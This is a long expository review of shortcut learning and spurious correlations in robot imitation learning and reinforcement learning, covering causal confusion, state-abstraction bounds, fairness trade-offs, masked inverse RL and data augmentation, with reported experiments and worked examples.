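For a test on a real arm, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two sets of 20 demonstrations. The left camera recorded every demonstration of "place tissue bag into the plate", and the right camera recorded every demonstration of "place snack bag into the plate". Both bags were on the table each time, so either the camera view or the instruction was enough to identify the task. The researchers then swapped the cameras.

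| Training data | Success with swapped cameras | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| Original two sets | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| With a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0.75 | 0 |
| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The third object works as a bridge between the two sets. It leaves the original correlation in place, since the tissue bag still appears as a target only in front of the left camera. But each camera now goes with two instructions, and if they are equally common, H(ℓ | v) rises from zero to as much as one bit. The instruction becomes worth reading. (If the third object were visible only in its own recordings, the picture would give the task away again.)

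For the last row, Xing and colleagues used an image-generation model to redraw each picture as the other camera would have seen it. This breaks the correlation directly and needs no new recordings. Each condition had ten trials, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.55 could easily be chance, while the rise from 0.20 to 0.75 is less likely to be. The bridge also added demonstrations, so a comparison with the same number of extra recordings under the old pairings would have shown how much of the gain came from the way the demonstrations were arranged rather than from their number.

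Swapping objects between pictures also helped. In another pair of training sets, a banana appeared only on a yellow tablecloth in front of the left camera, and a watermelon only on the bare table in front of the right one. Xing and colleagues cut each fruit out of its pictures, filled in the background, and pasted in the other fruit, adding the original back as a distractor. The shortcut score on the real robot arm fell from 0.8 to about 0.25.

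For new datasets, they recommend varying relevant and spurious factors independently within each sub-dataset and making sure that sub-datasets overlap in the most important factors. Factors that are hard to vary can stay fixed across all sub-datasets. They don't identify which shortcuts the policies trained on Open X-Embodiment use, and they haven't tried their augmentation methods on a collection of that size.

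### Brake lights and repeated actions

Researchers knew about this failure before robots took written instructions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy that receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the demonstrations almost perfectly but is useless on the road. When the dashboard is covered, the policy has to look for pedestrians and drives well. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, though it is now commonly known as causal confusion. An agent with this problem typically performs worse when it is given more information.

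In an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulator, one policy received the car's recent path and another didn't. The first predicted held-out demonstrations better, but it drove only about half as far as the second and had nearly twice as many collisions. The held-out demonstrations couldn't reveal the fault because they contained the same correlation as the training data.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the most common case, in which the agent repeats the expert's previous action. For example, a recording might show a car waiting at a red light and driving off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the last action matches the recording at every moment except when the light changes, but it never starts the car moving when it drives. Wen and colleagues expect this problem when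 an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the agent can work out past actions from its observations. In six simulated control tasks, they found that the agents' next actions were easier to predict from previous ones than the experts' were. Some simulated runners never left their resting position.

In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained by ordinary regression still copied their past actions too much, but diffusion policies depended on past actions less than the experts did. To correct this, they trained the diffusion policies to predict past actions as well as future ones. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) later found no clear benefit from that step alone.

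In *BPP* (2026), policies with access to past observations did much better when they learned to predict 50 actions at a time rather than 10, even if they carried out only 10 before predicting again. This is probably because a longer stretch more often includes a change of movement, so repeating the last action no longer scores well.

### When copying is an exact solution

More varied demonstrations should help in the traffic-light case, because each extra light change adds a moment when copying fails. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which more data doesn't remove the shortcut.

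The robot runs a large base model whose weights stay fixed. At each step, the base model proposes an action a_b, and a small network called a residual head adds a correction Δ. When the robot goes wrong, a person takes over and performs another action, a_h. The head learns from the difference, a_h − a_b. Giving the head a_b as an input seems natural, because that is the action it has to correct.

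However, the head's error is then

Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h,

and the right-hand side is the error of a policy a_b + Δ that imitates the person directly. Because the head receives a_b, it can subtract it exactly and put any other action in its place. Guo and colleagues prove that the two learning problems have the same solutions. A head that cancels the base model and tries to learn the whole movement from scratch is therefore solving its training problem correctly. They call the shortcut "the exact solution of the imitation problem, which no amount of data removes".

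The theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain the damage by itself, because imitating the person directly would produce a good policy if corrections were unlimited. The damage occurs because a small network has to learn a whole movement from a few takeovers, in situations where the base model failed. The theorem would also apply to a head without a_b if the head could infer the base model's action from the camera images. In practice, the difference seems to be that subtracting an input is much easier than reconstructing a large model's output.

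An experiment supports that reading. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base model succeeded in 57.5 percent of trials. A head that received only the length of the base model's intended step raised this to 95 percent. A head that received the full action lowered it to 40 percent, although the average overlap between pad and target rose from 39.3 to 50.9 percent.

### A language model that searches because of a tag

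Reinforcement learning can produce shortcuts too, including in agents that work only with text. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward for a correct final answer. In each experiment, they added the same irrelevant text to every factual question, such as a line that looked like a reference to a web index. After 30 training steps, they gave the model mathematics problems with and without that text.

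The web-index line raised the share of needless searches from 2.7 to 22.6 percent on hard problems and from 0.9 to 40.1 percent on school-level ones. Models trained without the line hardly reacted to it. On the school-level problems, the model's accuracy was 83.0 percent with the line and 84.4 percent without it, so someone checking only the answers would probably have noticed nothing. A needless search did not reduce the model's reward as long as the model ignored the result.

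Not every irrelevant text had this effect. When Yang and colleagues added code-like text, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems instead, needless Python use on factual questions did not rise comparably. The model had improved a lot at factual questions during training but hardly at all at mathematics, so it may not have had a reliable habit for the text to trigger. To separate this explanation from the effect of the text's meaning, they added the code-like text to the factual questions, and needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. The shortcut seems to need both a tool that the model has learned to use well and a text that suggests that tool.

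Yang and colleagues also weakened the correlation, using a formatting instruction as the added text. The table shows how much the instruction increased needless searches on the hard problems.

| Share of training examples with the added text that were factual questions | Increase in needless searches, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
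| 50% | 2.1 |

Each row comes from a single training run, so the sharp drop between 80 and 70 percent may not be a general threshold. Still, an imperfect correlation can cause trouble. At 80 percent, one in five examples with the added text was a mathematics problem, yet the model learned to search when the text was present.

The model still took some account of the kind of question, since it didn't run a search on most mathematics problems with the web-index line. The effect almost disappeared when Yang and colleagues subtracted half a point for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary.

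### When the correlation does no harm

A shortcut does no harm if the correlation behind it also holds where the agent works. De Haan and colleagues make this point about ordinary supervised learning, where training and test data come from the same source. If the drawers in a factory always need opening, a robot that opens every drawer without reading the instruction does its job. If the scene predicts the instruction 95 percent of the time in deployment, as it did in training, a robot that follows the scene can still pick the right task 95 percent of the time.

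Even a factor that never varies during training can affect an agent when it changes later. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one arm to the other, with six other cubes always in the same places. The robot succeeded in 89 percent of trials with those cubes present and in 23 percent after the researchers removed them. The six cubes were the same in every training recording, so they couldn't predict anything in that data, but the policy had never learned to work without them, a flaw that would go unnoticed in a workplace where the cubes stayed in place.

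The agent's own actions can break the correlation, even when the road, the car and the pedestrians are exactly as they were in training. In the demonstrations, the brake light came on because a person had noticed a pedestrian and braked. When the policy drives, the light comes on only if the policy brakes, so it doesn't brake until it gets a signal that only its own braking can produce.

A high success rate can also hide which requests fail. The robot that follows the scene gets the rare 5 percent of instructions wrong, which are the ones the person needed to give because the scene didn't make the task obvious.

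## What each kind of error costs in training data and performance

An agent that responds to an irrelevant factor mainly takes longer to train, while one that misses a relevant factor is limited in how well it can ever perform. Early in training, both errors can produce equally poor results, so a low score alone isn't enough to identify the error.

### A table with 64 rows

Suppose a robot arm has to reach for a block on the left or right side of a table. The side is the only relevant factor. Five irrelevant factors also vary, each with two values: the lamp is on or off, the curtain is open or closed, the tablecloth is light or dark, the block is red or blue, and the door is open or shut. All combinations are equally common.

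The arm learns with a lookup table that has a separate row for every distinct situation, and it learns nothing about one row from another. Its feedback is noisy, so it needs 20 trials per situation to learn which way to reach. Until then it guesses, and half its guesses are right.

| Factors the arm uses | Distinct situations | Trials needed | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 64 | 1,280 | 100% |
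| Side of the block only | 2 | 40 | 100% |
| The five irrelevant factors | 32 | 640 | 50% |
| Lamp only | 2 | 40 | 50% |
| Lamp only, when it agrees with the side 90% of the time | 2 | 40 | 90% until the correlation breaks |

Each irrelevant factor doubles the number of trials needed. Five more would raise it from 1,280 to 40,960, but the arm would still reach 100 percent. If the side of the block is omitted, extra trials don't help, because in every row the block is on the left in half of the trials.

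In the last row of the table, the lamp is usually on when the block is on the left and off when the block is on the right. If someone moves the arm to a room where the lamp is unrelated to the block's position, success falls from 90 to 50 percent. If the new room reverses the pattern, success falls to 10 percent.

This shortcut looks very good when there are few trials. After 40 trials, an arm that uses all six factors and fills its table row by row has learned 2 of 64 situations and succeeds about 52 percent of the time. It overtakes the 90 percent arm only after four fifths of its 1,280 trials. Someone who compared the two after a few hundred trials would pick the 90 percent arm, despite its blind spot.

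The correlation also slows training for an arm that uses everything. The 32 of the 64 situations in which the lamp and the block disagree now make up only a tenth of the trials. If the arm can't choose its situations, it needs 6,400 trials to encounter each of those 32 an average of 20 times.

Table lookup exaggerates how much extra training data irrelevant factors require. A neural network can apply what it learns with the lamp on to situations with the lamp off, so it may need far fewer than 1,280 trials. The 50 percent limit, however, holds for any learner, because nothing it computes from the lamp can identify the side of the block.

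### Which situations an agent can safely merge

A robot arm that ignores the lamp treats situations that differ only in the lamp as the same. Researchers call this state abstraction. Whether it does harm depends on what the merged situations have in common. Much of the theory concerns the value of an action, which is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy.

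Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe five rules for merging situations and restate what they had proved about each in 2006. The table shows whether an agent that applies each rule still finds a policy that is best in the original problem, either by planning with a model of the merged situations or by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience.

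| Merge situations only if they share | Planning finds a best policy | Q-learning finds a best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of what happens next | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

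In one example, a small grid world has a colour variable that changes the reward for a useless action but never changes which action is best. Colour is a relevant factor because that reward depends on it, but an agent can ignore it and still act as well as possible.

Merging two situations can lead an agent to a worse policy even when the same action is best in both. Suppose a robot can fetch a box from a near shelf or a far one. The far box is worth 1 and the near box nothing, but going to the near shelf earns 0.1 for saved effort. Lifting is the right action at both shelves, so a rule that only compares best actions allows the robot to merge them. Averaging their values then makes lifting appear to be worth 0.5 at either shelf. The near shelf seems to be worth 0.6 in total and the far one 0.5, so the robot goes to the near shelf and earns 0.1 instead of 1. The merged table can still represent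 the best policy, going to the far shelf and lifting, but planning with averaged values doesn't find it.

In practice, few situations have exactly equal values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, bound the loss when the values are only similar. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, with γ below 1. If the value of each action under the best policy never differs by more than ε between merged situations, the agent loses at most

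2ε / (1 − γ)².

Merging shifts the estimated value of each action by at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent could overrate a poor action and underrate the best one by that amount each, so it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) on a single choice. Adding up these losses over all future steps gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

For the lamp, ε is zero, and so is the loss. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible total reward is 10. An ε of 0.01 limits the loss to 2, but an ε of 0.05 limits it only to 10, which guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.99, an ε of just 0.005 also guarantees nothing.

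A related bound covers situations with similar rewards and similar probabilities for what happens next. It also grows with the number of situations, and for 64 situations with γ = 0.9, it becomes vacuous when ε reaches about 0.00009. These bounds describe the worst case, and an actual agent may lose much less. But they give little assurance that a factor can be safely dropped in a long task because it matters "only slightly".

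### When merged situations need different actions

*Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) points out that abstraction can speed up learning, but it discards information and may leave an agent unable to represent a good policy. This happens when the abstraction merges situations that need different actions. The agent then can't tell from its current input what to do, and the problem becomes partially observed.

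*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a minimal example with two states and two actions, which can be illustrated with an arm and two trays. When the block is in the left tray, pushing right moves it to the other tray and gives a reward of R, while pushing left does nothing and gives a reward of −R. When the block is in the right tray, the arm has to push left. An arm that can detect the block earns R at every step. The table shows what happens when it can't, for R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

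| Policy | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Uses the block's position | 10 |
| Always pushes the same way, with a lucky start | −8 |
| Pushes left or right at random | 0 on average |
| Alternates left and right, with an unlucky start | 8 |

An arm that always pushes the same way falls short of the best possible total by 2γR/(1 − γ), which is 18 here. Singh and colleagues note that this loss can be arbitrarily high because R can be any size, but a larger R also raises the best total in the same proportion. It is more telling that the arm does worse than one that pushes at random. Many trained policies output one fixed action for each input, and in this example no such policy does better than −8.

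Alternating works well because the previous push reveals where the block is. An agent with memory can therefore recover some of what its current input lacks. Singh and colleagues show that, in general, even the best policy without memory can fall far short. They also show that Q-learning's values are less reliable in such problems because they depend on how the agent behaved while learning.

A missing relevant factor can also slow learning. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) gives the example of a ground vehicle whose input doesn't include the terrain. The same speed and steering command moves the vehicle in very different ways from what appears to be the same state. This variation looks like noise to a learner, which needs more data to average it out. When Murillo-González and Liu had the vehicle infer its current conditions from its recent motion, it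 needed substantially less data and outperformed the reinforcement-learning methods they compared it with.

### Learning without knowing which factors matter

In the table-lookup example, an arm could learn from 40 trials only because someone had already specified which factor to keep. Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, worked out how much data an agent needs if it has to discover what to keep itself.

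ExoRL is an algorithm for settings with d factors, each with S possible values, where at most k factors respond to the agent's actions or affect its reward. A method that treats every combination of values as a separate situation needs a number of attempts that grows with Sᵈ. ExoRL needs a number polynomial in Sᵏ and the logarithm of d. With binary factors and k = 1, going from 6 factors to 30 raises Sᵈ from 64 to about a billion, while Sᵏ stays at 2 and the logarithm of d less than doubles. The theorem proves that the number of attempts doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of irrelevant factors, but it leaves out the constants, so it doesn't give the number of attempts a real robot needs.

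Finding the relevant factors is difficult because an action may affect a factor only in situations that take deliberate planning to reach. An agent that first tests all the factors and then explores could miss such a factor. ExoRL, the algorithm from Efroni and colleagues, therefore alternates between testing and exploring. For each step of an attempt, it collects data with the exploratory policies it has already found and uses a statistical test to select factors that the agent can influence. It then builds policies for the next step from those factors alone. It never has to prove that a factor is irrelevant, which could take an impractical amount of data if the actions have only a tiny effect.

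The guarantee has several conditions:

- The user knows an upper limit on k.
- If the relevant factors can take on some combination of values at a given step, at least one policy produces that combination with a probability of η or more. The required data grows with 1/η².
- The irrelevant factors don't respond to the agent's actions, and their starting values are independent of the relevant ones.

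Some spurious factors break the last condition. A shadow that moves with the arm responds to the arm's actions, so it would have to count towards k, and each extra binary factor doubles Sᵏ. If all the high lifts happen in the morning sun, brightness and the required lift aren't independent at the start, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The agent in this setting also receives the factors as separate values. A camera-based agent first has to extract them from pixels, a problem that Efroni and colleagues deliberately set aside.

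### Invariance to a correlated factor

Making an agent invariant to brightness does not hurt its performance if brightness is unrelated to the right action. If the two are correlated, some ways of enforcing invariance force the agent to make mistakes.

Suppose a high lift is right in 80 percent of cases with the lamp on and in 30 percent with it off. The arm could always work out the right lift from the block and the instruction, without using the lamp. To make sure the lamp has no influence, someone then trains the arm to choose high lifts equally often whether the lamp is on or off.

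Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that this requirement has a price. Let p be the share of high lifts that the arm chooses. With the lamp on, 80 percent of cases call for a high lift, so at least |0.8 − p| of the arm's choices must be wrong. With the lamp off, at least |p − 0.3| must be wrong. Therefore

error with lamp on + error with lamp off ≥ |0.8 − p| + |p − 0.3| ≥ 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

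For example, p = 0.5 gives error rates of at least 30 and 20 percent under the two settings. Whatever p is, the error rate is 25 percent or more under at least one of them. No network design or amount of data changes this.

The bound applies to statistical independence, which is a stronger requirement than the invariance most people want. If someone switched the lamp on or off and changed nothing else, the perfect arm would make the same choice. It still lifts high more often when the lamp is on, because more of those cases need a high lift, and training for independence penalizes this difference.

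A common method trains a second network to predict the lamp setting from the representation, and trains the encoder to make those predictions fail. But the right lift helps predict the lamp setting, so the encoder can fully succeed only by losing some of the information about the right lift.

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in rare cases. If the lamp is off in only 5 percent of cases, an arm with p = 0.8 can make no errors with the lamp on and be wrong half the time with it off. Its overall error rate is then 2.5 percent.

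Zhao and Gordon wrote about fairness, where the factor is a protected attribute such as gender and the independence requirement is called demographic parity. Fairness is also relevant to robots. Just before their warning about blinded agents, Lee and colleagues suggest that weak labels could make an agent fair by making it invariant to race or gender.

To test the theory, Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict from US census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women did. They then applied increasing pressure to make the representation independent of gender.

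| Strength of the push towards independence | Gap between the groups in predicted high earners | Sum of the two groups' error rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 |

The errors rise as the gap shrinks, as the theory suggests, but they are much larger than the bound requires. When some gap remains, the bound requires only that the errors sum to at least the difference in base rates minus the gap. At the strongest setting, that minimum is 0.197 − 0.028 = 0.169, less than half the measured 0.360. Most of the increase came between strengths 5 and 50, so an engineer who raised the setting over that range to be safe would have added a lot of error while hardly reducing the gap.

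Two changes can resolve the conflict. The first is to require only accuracy parity, which means equal error rates in both groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect predictor can meet this weaker requirement. The second is to change the data so that high lifts are equally common with the lamp on and off. The bound then falls to zero, and the arm can be both independent of the lamp and correct.

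### The 2020 experiments

*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* measured how much time an agent saves when it doesn't have to practise irrelevant goals. Lee and colleagues compared weakly-supervised control with HER, RIG and SkewFit, three methods from 2017 to 2019. In their experiments, all three chose goals and measured distances in an autoencoder's code, without any information about which factors matter. SkewFit also favoured goals that the agent had rarely reached. Every method started from the same images.

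In simulated pushing, lifting and door-opening tasks, weakly-supervised control's lead grew as the scenes became more complex. To check whether the labels alone explained this, Lee and colleagues trained the autoencoder in a version of SkewFit to predict the exact factor values. That version still did worse than weakly-supervised control, although its labels were more informative. Encoding the relevant factors apparently helped less than restricting the goals to them.

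The autoencoder's code may also have been too small. In the pushing tasks, the earlier methods used a code of only four numbers, since small codes worked best for them. A scene with three objects has eight coordinates, two for the robot's hand and six for the objects. For each coordinate of the object the robot had to push, Lee and colleagues found the number in the code that correlated with it most strongly. With one object on the table, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.65. With three objects, they fell to 0.12 and 0.15, compared with 0.96 and 0.92 for the code learned from weak labels.

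This test would miss a position spread over several numbers, so it doesn't prove that the autoencoder had lost the object. But eight coordinates don't fit easily into four numbers, and nothing in an autoencoder's training makes it prioritise the object that matters. In a code this small, irrelevant factors can slow learning and may also displace a relevant one.

Even without labels for the hand's position or the lighting, weakly-supervised control still beat SkewFit. For a scene with three objects and changing lights, leaving out these labels reduces the number of answers needed for 1,024 pairs of images from 9,216 to 6,144, at one answer per factor for each pair.

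Lee and colleagues also varied the number of labelled pairs from 128 to 4,096. To outperform SkewFit, their method needed 128 pairs for opening a door under changing lights, 256 for lifting a block with changing lights and colours, and 1,024 for pushing, with one object or three. They concluded that about 1,024 pairs are generally enough, which is less than one percent of the 130,816 possible pairs in a set of 512 images.

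The next table shows how strongly the code correlated with three of the true factors in the pushing task with three objects and changing lights.

| Labelled pairs | Lighting | Target object, x | Target object, y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 256 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 512 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 1,024 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 2,048 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

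With few labels, the code captures the irrelevant lighting well but the relevant object poorly, probably because the lighting changes the whole image while the object covers only a few of its 48 by 48 pixels. An average over all factors would therefore overstate how useful a code trained on 128 pairs is for pushing. Checking the relevant factors separately gives a better indication of whether there are enough labels.

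### Removing irrelevant detail without labels

Newer methods for camera-based agents are designed to save the same training time without asking people about factors. They rely on another source of information about what matters, and that source determines which relevant factors they might drop.

An encoder trained to reconstruct images has to store whatever is on a television in the background. RePo, a method by Zhu and colleagues, doesn't use reconstruction. It trains the representation to predict rewards, and penalises information from a new image that the agent couldn't have predicted from its previous representation and action. The television programme is unpredictable and has no effect on the reward, so this training favours leaving it out. It would also favour leaving out the colour of blocks if none of the training tasks rewarded sorting by colour. If a robot later had to sort blocks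 by colour, its representation might no longer contain that information.

In 2026, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, split the representation into two parts and gave the policy only the part meant to be relevant. Their method makes an altered copy of each camera image, for instance by blending in another picture. Three training objectives then shape the split:

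- The relevant part has to be the same for the original image and the altered copy.
- The relevant part of the copy and the irrelevant part of the original, taken together, have to be enough to rebuild the original's full code.
- The relevant part and the agent's action have to predict the relevant part of the next image.

Wang and colleagues added the prediction objective because the other two only separate content from style. An agent's own shadow, for example, can count as content without mattering to the task. The prediction objective may not always remove the shadow, since a shadow that follows the agent is fairly predictable from the agent's actions.

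On simulated control tasks and robotic manipulation, their agents learned from less data than agents trained with earlier methods and coped better with unfamiliar backgrounds and colours. So the saving in training time that Lee and colleagues obtained with labels does not require labels, at least on such benchmarks.

The choice of alterations determines what counts as relevant, in place of the relevance labels. One alteration, random convolution, changes the colours and textures in the image, and the relevant part of the representation has to stay the same when it does. This suits a robot arm that lifts blocks of any colour, but it would push an arm that sorts blocks by colour to discard the colour information it needs.

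## Choosing which factors to declare irrelevant, and how strictly

A factor's relevance depends on the task, so anyone marking factors as irrelevant should start with the tasks. Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, give the example of a robot that stacks a blue cube in one task and a red cube in the next. They suggest that keeping features the current task doesn't need may be important.

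### From a list of tasks to a list of marks

A designer can first list every task the agent may face, including tasks that have no recorded data yet. The designer can then list the factors that vary in the dataset or could vary where the agent will work, and mark a factor irrelevant only if no listed task depends on it. The table shows this process for a robot arm that lifts blocks now and will later sort them by colour.

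| Factor | Lifting | Sorting | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the block | Needed | Needed | Relevant |
| Height of the block | Needed | Needed | Relevant |
| Colour of the block | Not needed | Needed | Relevant |
| Brightness of the room | Not needed | Not needed | Irrelevant |
| Size of the block's shadow | Not needed | Not needed | None yet |

Neither task needs the shadow, but its size changes with the block's height, so a method that removes the shadow may also remove the height. It is safer not to mark such a factor as irrelevant, or any factor whose relevance people disagree about, because keeping an unneeded factor mostly increases the training data required, while removing a needed one limits how well the agent can ever perform.

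If the agent must learn many tasks, few factors will be irrelevant to all of them, so declaring factors irrelevant helps much less. If the agent receives instructions, each instruction can have its own list of irrelevant factors instead of one list for the whole dataset. Colour would then be on the list for "lift the block" but not for "sort the blocks".

The last choice is how the marks enter training.

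| Method | What training does with an irrelevant factor | Effect of a wrong mark |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the input | Withholds it from the agent | The agent loses the information |
| Penalising sensitivity | Discourages the output from changing with it | The agent can still use the factor if the data depend on it strongly enough |
| Data augmentation | Gives it random values | The agent learns to disregard it |
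| Removal from the representation | Takes out whatever predicts it | The agent loses the information, often along with correlated factors |
| Learned mask | Sets a weight for each input, without any marks | There are no marks, but training may keep the wrong inputs |

### Deleting inputs and penalising them

Hwang and colleagues compared the first two methods directly in Masked IRL. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations. In their task, a robot arm carries a mug, and the state consists of 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

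A network r(s | ℓ) gives the reward for state s under instruction ℓ, and a path's total reward R is the sum over its states. The network is trained to make the recorded paths as likely as possible, on the assumption that a person chooses a path with probability proportional to e^R. This method alone is the language-conditioned baseline. With few demonstrations, its reward for "Stay close to the table" may well depend on where the laptop happened to be.

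Masked IRL adds a penalty based on the mask m, in which mⱼ is 1 if entry j matters to the instruction and 0 if it doesn't:

L_mask = E Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|.

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with a random number between 0 and 1 added to entry j, and E is the average over demonstrations. The penalty applies whenever the reward changes with an entry that the mask marks as irrelevant. Training minimises the baseline's loss plus λ times this penalty, with λ set to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

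A simple case shows why this tolerates some wrong marks. If the reward is linear and entry j has weight w, adding noise ε changes the reward by wε, which averages |w|/2 in size. Suppose the mask wrongly excludes an entry whose weight should be 1, and a different weight adds an error of ½(w − 1)² to the baseline's loss. Training then minimises

½(w − 1)² + λ|w|/2,

which is smallest at w = 1 − λ/2 as long as λ is below 2. With λ = 0.4 the entry keeps a weight of 0.8, so the reward still depends on it. From λ = 2 upwards the weight is exactly zero, and the penalty has the same effect as deletion. (The scale of the error is invented, so these values of λ aren't comparable with the 10 and 1 above.)

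In simulation, Hwang and colleagues built preferences from five properties of a path: its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. A simulated person could want more of each property, want less of it or not care, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding indifference to all five. The reward models trained on 40 of these preferences and adapted to 30 new ones. Hwang and colleagues scored the models by win rate, the share of path pairs in which the learned reward was higher for the path the simulated person preferred.

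Each masking method ran with perfect "oracle" masks, derived from the true preference, and again with masks from GPT-4o. Deletion and the penalty both beat the baseline with oracle masks. With GPT-4o's masks, the penalty still matched or beat it, but deletion did poorly, especially with more demonstrations.

That makes sense because a model with fewer inputs has fewer accidental patterns to fit, which can make up for a missing input when there are few demonstrations. More demonstrations weaken the accidental patterns but can't restore the missing input.

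To match the penalty method's win rate, the baseline needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations, and deletion up to 33 percent more. (The 33 percent looks mild next to deletion's poor results with GPT-4o's masks, so it may mostly reflect the oracle ones.)

The team also recorded 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm, covering 50 preferences. They measured regret, the true reward that a robot gives up by choosing the path its learned reward ranks highest instead of the best available path. Compared with the baseline, the penalty method reduced regret by 59.4 percent with oracle masks and by 44.8 percent with GPT-4o's. Wrong marks therefore reduced the benefit under the soft penalty too, but most of it remained.

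### Errors in the language model's masks

A mask that keeps irrelevant entries has lower precision, which is the share of kept entries that are relevant. Dropping relevant entries lowers its recall, the share of relevant entries that it keeps. Hwang and colleagues report both measures for six simple preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. The ambiguous instructions left out either the object ("Stay away") or the relation ("Table").

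| Instruction given to GPT-4o | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o kept everything that mattered, but about one in five of the entries it kept was unnecessary. Keeping an unnecessary entry is less harmful than dropping one that matters, since the agent can still learn during training that the extra entry is irrelevant.

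A task usually needs several entries at once, so a recall of 0.910 can still leave many masks incomplete. "Stay away from the laptop" needs six entries, three for the gripper and three for the laptop. If GPT-4o dropped each one independently 9 percent of the time, it would keep all six in about 57 percent of masks (0.91⁶).

The model's errors probably aren't independent, because if it misunderstands "Stay away", it is likely to drop the laptop's three numbers together. If every faulty mask lacked exactly those three, the same recall would mean that 82 percent of masks were complete and 18 percent left out the laptop. Average recall can't distinguish grouped errors like these from independent ones, so anyone checking masks should count how many are complete.

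To clarify an instruction, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggested what the person had meant. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 percent of the time. Recall fell from 0.910 to 0.882 with clarification, although Hwang and colleagues write that every measure improved. The drop is only about as large as its standard error, so it may be due to chance. A real drop would be unsurprising, because a model that picks one object misses the right one whenever it picks wrong.

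Clarified instructions still improved rewards on new preferences for all the methods. The masks can't account for all of that gain, since the baseline, which uses no masks, improved too.

Deletion did poorly in the main comparison even though recall was perfect for clear instructions, probably because the comparison included harder preferences, with up to five properties at once. Some involved the mug's orientation, for which GPT-4o had to pick the right entries of a rotation matrix. Recall on simple instructions is therefore a weak argument for deleting inputs when the instructions are complicated.

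### Randomising a factor

Data augmentation alters the training images but keeps the recorded actions, so each alteration labels the factor it changes as irrelevant to the action, even if nobody intended that.

Agents learn to ignore quite specific things. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated arm with two cameras. They varied the textures and lighting of the whole scene in some training sets, and the colour of the target object in others. They then measured how much a policy's visual features changed when only the appearance changed, and divided this by how much they changed when the scene itself changed. A low ratio means that the features depend little on appearance.

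Varying the textures and lighting reduced the ratio for those properties from 0.216 to about 0.04. The ratio for target colour stayed at about 0.16, except in policies trained with varied target colours, where it fell to 0.048. These figures come from one training run per task and setting, with four moments from each task. Still, the contrast is large, and it fits a finding in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that random convolution, which changes an image's colours, helps agents cope with new colours, while blending in other pictures helps them cope with video backgrounds.

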